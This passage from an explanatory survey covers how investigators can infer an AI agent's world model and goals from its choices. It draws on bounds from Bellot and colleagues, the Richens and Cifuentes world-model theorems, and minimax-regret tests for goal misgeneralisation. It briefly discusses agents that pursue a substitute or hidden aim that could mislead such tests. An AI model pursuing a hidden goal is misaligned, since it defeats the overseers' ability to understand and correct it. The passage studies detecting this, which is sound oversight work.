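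Bellot and colleagues confirm this by constructing two models that fit the training data exactly. In one, treatment A would succeed for 20% of patients after the intervention and treatment B for 80%. In the other, A would succeed for 80% and B for 40%. Two AI systems with these models would behave identically in training but choose different treatments after the intervention.

The data still provide some information, since without them both bounds would be −1. If more than two thirds of the patients had been at level 1 in training, with the same success rates at that level, the investigator could have ruled out A. With only two treatments, this would also have made the AI strongly predictable.

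### What makes the bounds tighter?

Grounding in several environments helps. If the AI has also learned the effects of its actions in environments where someone had already fixed some of the variables, fewer models fit everything it has learned.

Knowledge of causes can help even more. Bellot and colleagues show that the bounds become tighter if a measured variable accounts for everything that blood pressure and recovery have in common. In the extreme case where nothing affects both, the training success rates of 50% for A and 100% for B carry over. The AI would then choose B, provided its own model also reflects this fact.

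Data from the new environment help when nobody knows exactly what has changed. Suppose the AI moves to an older population in which blood pressure works differently in some unknown way. Without further information, the investigator can't rule anything out, whatever happened in training. Knowing that 90% of the new patients are at level 1 raises the bound for B from −1 to −0.55, but the bound for A stays at −1.

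More realistic assumptions lower the bounds. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total, the bounds fall to −0.6 for B and −0.9 for A. (The paper reports −0.55 and −0.88, estimated by random sampling, which can miss the extremes.) The AI may also have learned a goal that only resembles the intended one. If at least 90% of the outcomes that count as successes for the doctors also count as successes for the AI, the bounds are −0.64 and −0.82. These bounds hold even if the two goals don't stay similar after the intervention.

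The investigator also needs to see the results of every action, including those the agent doesn't prefer. A finished policy that always takes the same action in a given state doesn't provide this data, so it has to come from the agent's exploration during training or from a model of the environment. The bounds also assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops.

### Recovering the agent's model from its choices

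An agent that can pursue many different goals reveals much more about its model. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals must have learned the transition probabilities of its environment, and that an investigator can recover them from its choices alone. The theorem has three assumptions:

- The environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, its transition probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other.
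- The agent observes the full state, and its action depends only on the goal and what has happened so far, with no randomness.
- For every goal that consists of at most n steps in a fixed order, or of a choice between several such sequences, the agent's probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the highest achievable one.

The proof uses goals that require the agent to commit to a prediction about how often something will happen. Suppose we want to know the probability P that a push opens a certain door, which closes again after each attempt. We give the agent a goal that it can achieve in two ways. It can take action a and then push the door 20 times with at most k successes, or take action b and then push the door 20 times with more than k successes. Its first action shows which result it treats as more likely.

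We repeat this for each k from 0 to 20. A perfect agent bets on "more than k" when k is small and on "at most k" when k is large, and it switches at the median number of successes. If P = 0.3, the probability of at most five successes is 0.42 and that of at most six is 0.61, so the agent switches at k = 6. Our estimate is 6/20 = 0.3, which happens to be exactly right. In general, the error is at most

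√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Twenty pushes correspond to n = 41, so for P = 0.3 the estimate is within 0.10 for a perfect agent and within 0.14 for one that succeeds half as often as possible. To get within 0.01, even a perfect agent would have to handle goals of about 4,200 steps. For rare transitions, the error can be large compared with the probability, so the agent may have learned little about rare events.

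The agent has to be competent at goals with several steps. Richens and colleagues also proved that choices about the immediate next state reveal nothing definite about the transition probabilities, because the agent only needs to know which action is most likely to work, not how likely it is to work.

They tested a simplified version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the third assumption. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and the error fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

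The theorem shows that the policy contains this information, but not that the agent uses it to plan. The procedure recovers the true probabilities, which an investigator who has the MDP already knows. A variant is more useful for studying intentions. If the agent is competent according to its own model, which may be wrong, the same procedure recovers that model. This could reveal errors like the blackjack agent's overestimate of its risk of going over 21, although that agent would first have to accept other goals.

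### Random choices and hidden states

Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends the theorem to agents that choose at random. The investigator now looks at which first action is more probable. The agent's success rate must be more than half of the best possible one (δ < 1/2), because an agent that always tosses a coin between the two bets already achieves half. With N pushes of the door, the error is at most

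√(2P(1 − P)L / N) + 2L/(3N) + 1/N, where L = log(2(1 − δ) / (1 − 2δ)).

For P = 0.3, 20 pushes and δ = 0.1, this gives 0.21, about twice the original bound of 0.11 for an agent without randomness.

The same bound holds when the agent can't observe the full state, and surprisingly, even when all states look the same to it. This is because there is no time limit, so an agent that moves at random will eventually make all the required attempts without recognising them. It only has to decide at the start which bet is better, which requires knowing the probability. Cifuentes points out that the result can fail if the goals refer to what the agent observes instead of the true states, and might also fail if slow success counted for less. The extension is therefore weak evidence about real agents with limited senses.

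Cifuentes also simplifies the goals. In the original proof, a goal such as "exactly 6 successes in 20 pushes" combines 38,760 sequences. For agents without randomness, the new proof needs only goals with two alternatives, such as three successes in a row or five failures in a row. If the agent chooses the first, P³ is at least about as large as (1 − P)⁵, and enough such comparisons determine P.

### Why a single fixed target is not enough

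The procedure changes the goal and checks whether the agent's choice changes. A policy with one fixed target can't respond to a new goal. If we assume the delivery robot wants only to arrive, its choice of the short route shows that it treats this route as at least as likely to succeed as any other. That choice fits the true probabilities, 0.95 for the short route and 0.90 for the long one, but it would also fit 0.30 and 0.20.

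The CoinRun agent and the simulated drivers are in the same position. Robots and language models that follow instructions are better candidates, but the theorem assumes that they competently pursue whatever goal they receive. This assumption is a serious limitation when the investigator suspects that the agent has a hidden aim. If the agent chooses between two bets partly to serve that aim, the procedure may misread its preference as a belief about probabilities.

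Even a perfect estimate of the transition probabilities may not be enough to predict how the agent will respond to an intervention. Richens and colleagues note that these probabilities don't show which of two parts of a state affects the other at the same moment. Similarly, the two models in the medical example differed even though both gave the right probabilities for everything that happened in training.

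### Choosing test environments

In a good test environment, the candidate goals require different actions. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) formalises this for variants of an environment, called levels. A level is non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a substitute goal is also optimal for the intended one. We would learn almost nothing about which goal the CoinRun agent has by running it on another thousand levels with the coin at the right-hand end.

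Average scores can also hide the difference. Suppose returns lie between 0 and 1, and only 1% of levels distinguish the two goals. An agent that pursues the substitute goal perfectly then loses at most 0.01 on average. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that training can produce this agent if it accepts any policy whose average return is within such a margin of the best possible. An evaluator who looks only at the average could also accept the agent.

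Their remedy is to train the agent on the levels where its regret is greatest, meaning that its return falls furthest short of the best policy's. If the agent ignores the intended goal, these will include levels where doing so lowers its return. They proved that an ideal version of this training prevents goal misgeneralisation if the rewards are correct in those levels too. In grid-world experiments, existing methods of this kind were more robust than standard training but did not always succeed.

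An investigator could use the same search on a finished policy to look for levels where the agent does much worse at the suspected goal than it could. Poor performance alone might reflect a lack of skill, so the investigator should also check whether another candidate goal explains what the agent did there.

Suppose that arriving is worth 1 to the delivery robot and that we have three candidates for the value of breaking the vase: 0, 0.2 and −0.05. All three fit the robot's choice of the short route. The table shows the best route under each candidate in three other houses.

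| Test house | Breakage worth 0 | Breakage worth 0.2 | Breakage worth −0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vase | Short | Short | Short |
| Vase moved, so that the two routes swap their risks of breaking it | Short | Long | Short |
| Vase in its old place, long route arrives with probability 0.94 | Short | Short | Long |

The house without a vase is useless for this purpose, although it might look like a natural control. Each of the other two houses distinguishes one candidate from the rest, so the investigator needs both.

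The differences in value should also be large enough for a slightly unreliable robot to choose consistently. In the second house, the candidates worth 0 and 0.2 each prefer their route by only 0.05. The investigator could instead offer one action that arrives with probability 0.95 and never breaks the vase, and another that arrives with probability 0.85 and always breaks it. Each candidate would then prefer its action by 0.10.

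None of these tests would distinguish a robot that takes the short route out of habit from one that values only arriving. To tell them apart, the investigator could put an obstacle on the short route that the robot can see and that lowers the chance of success there to 0.60.
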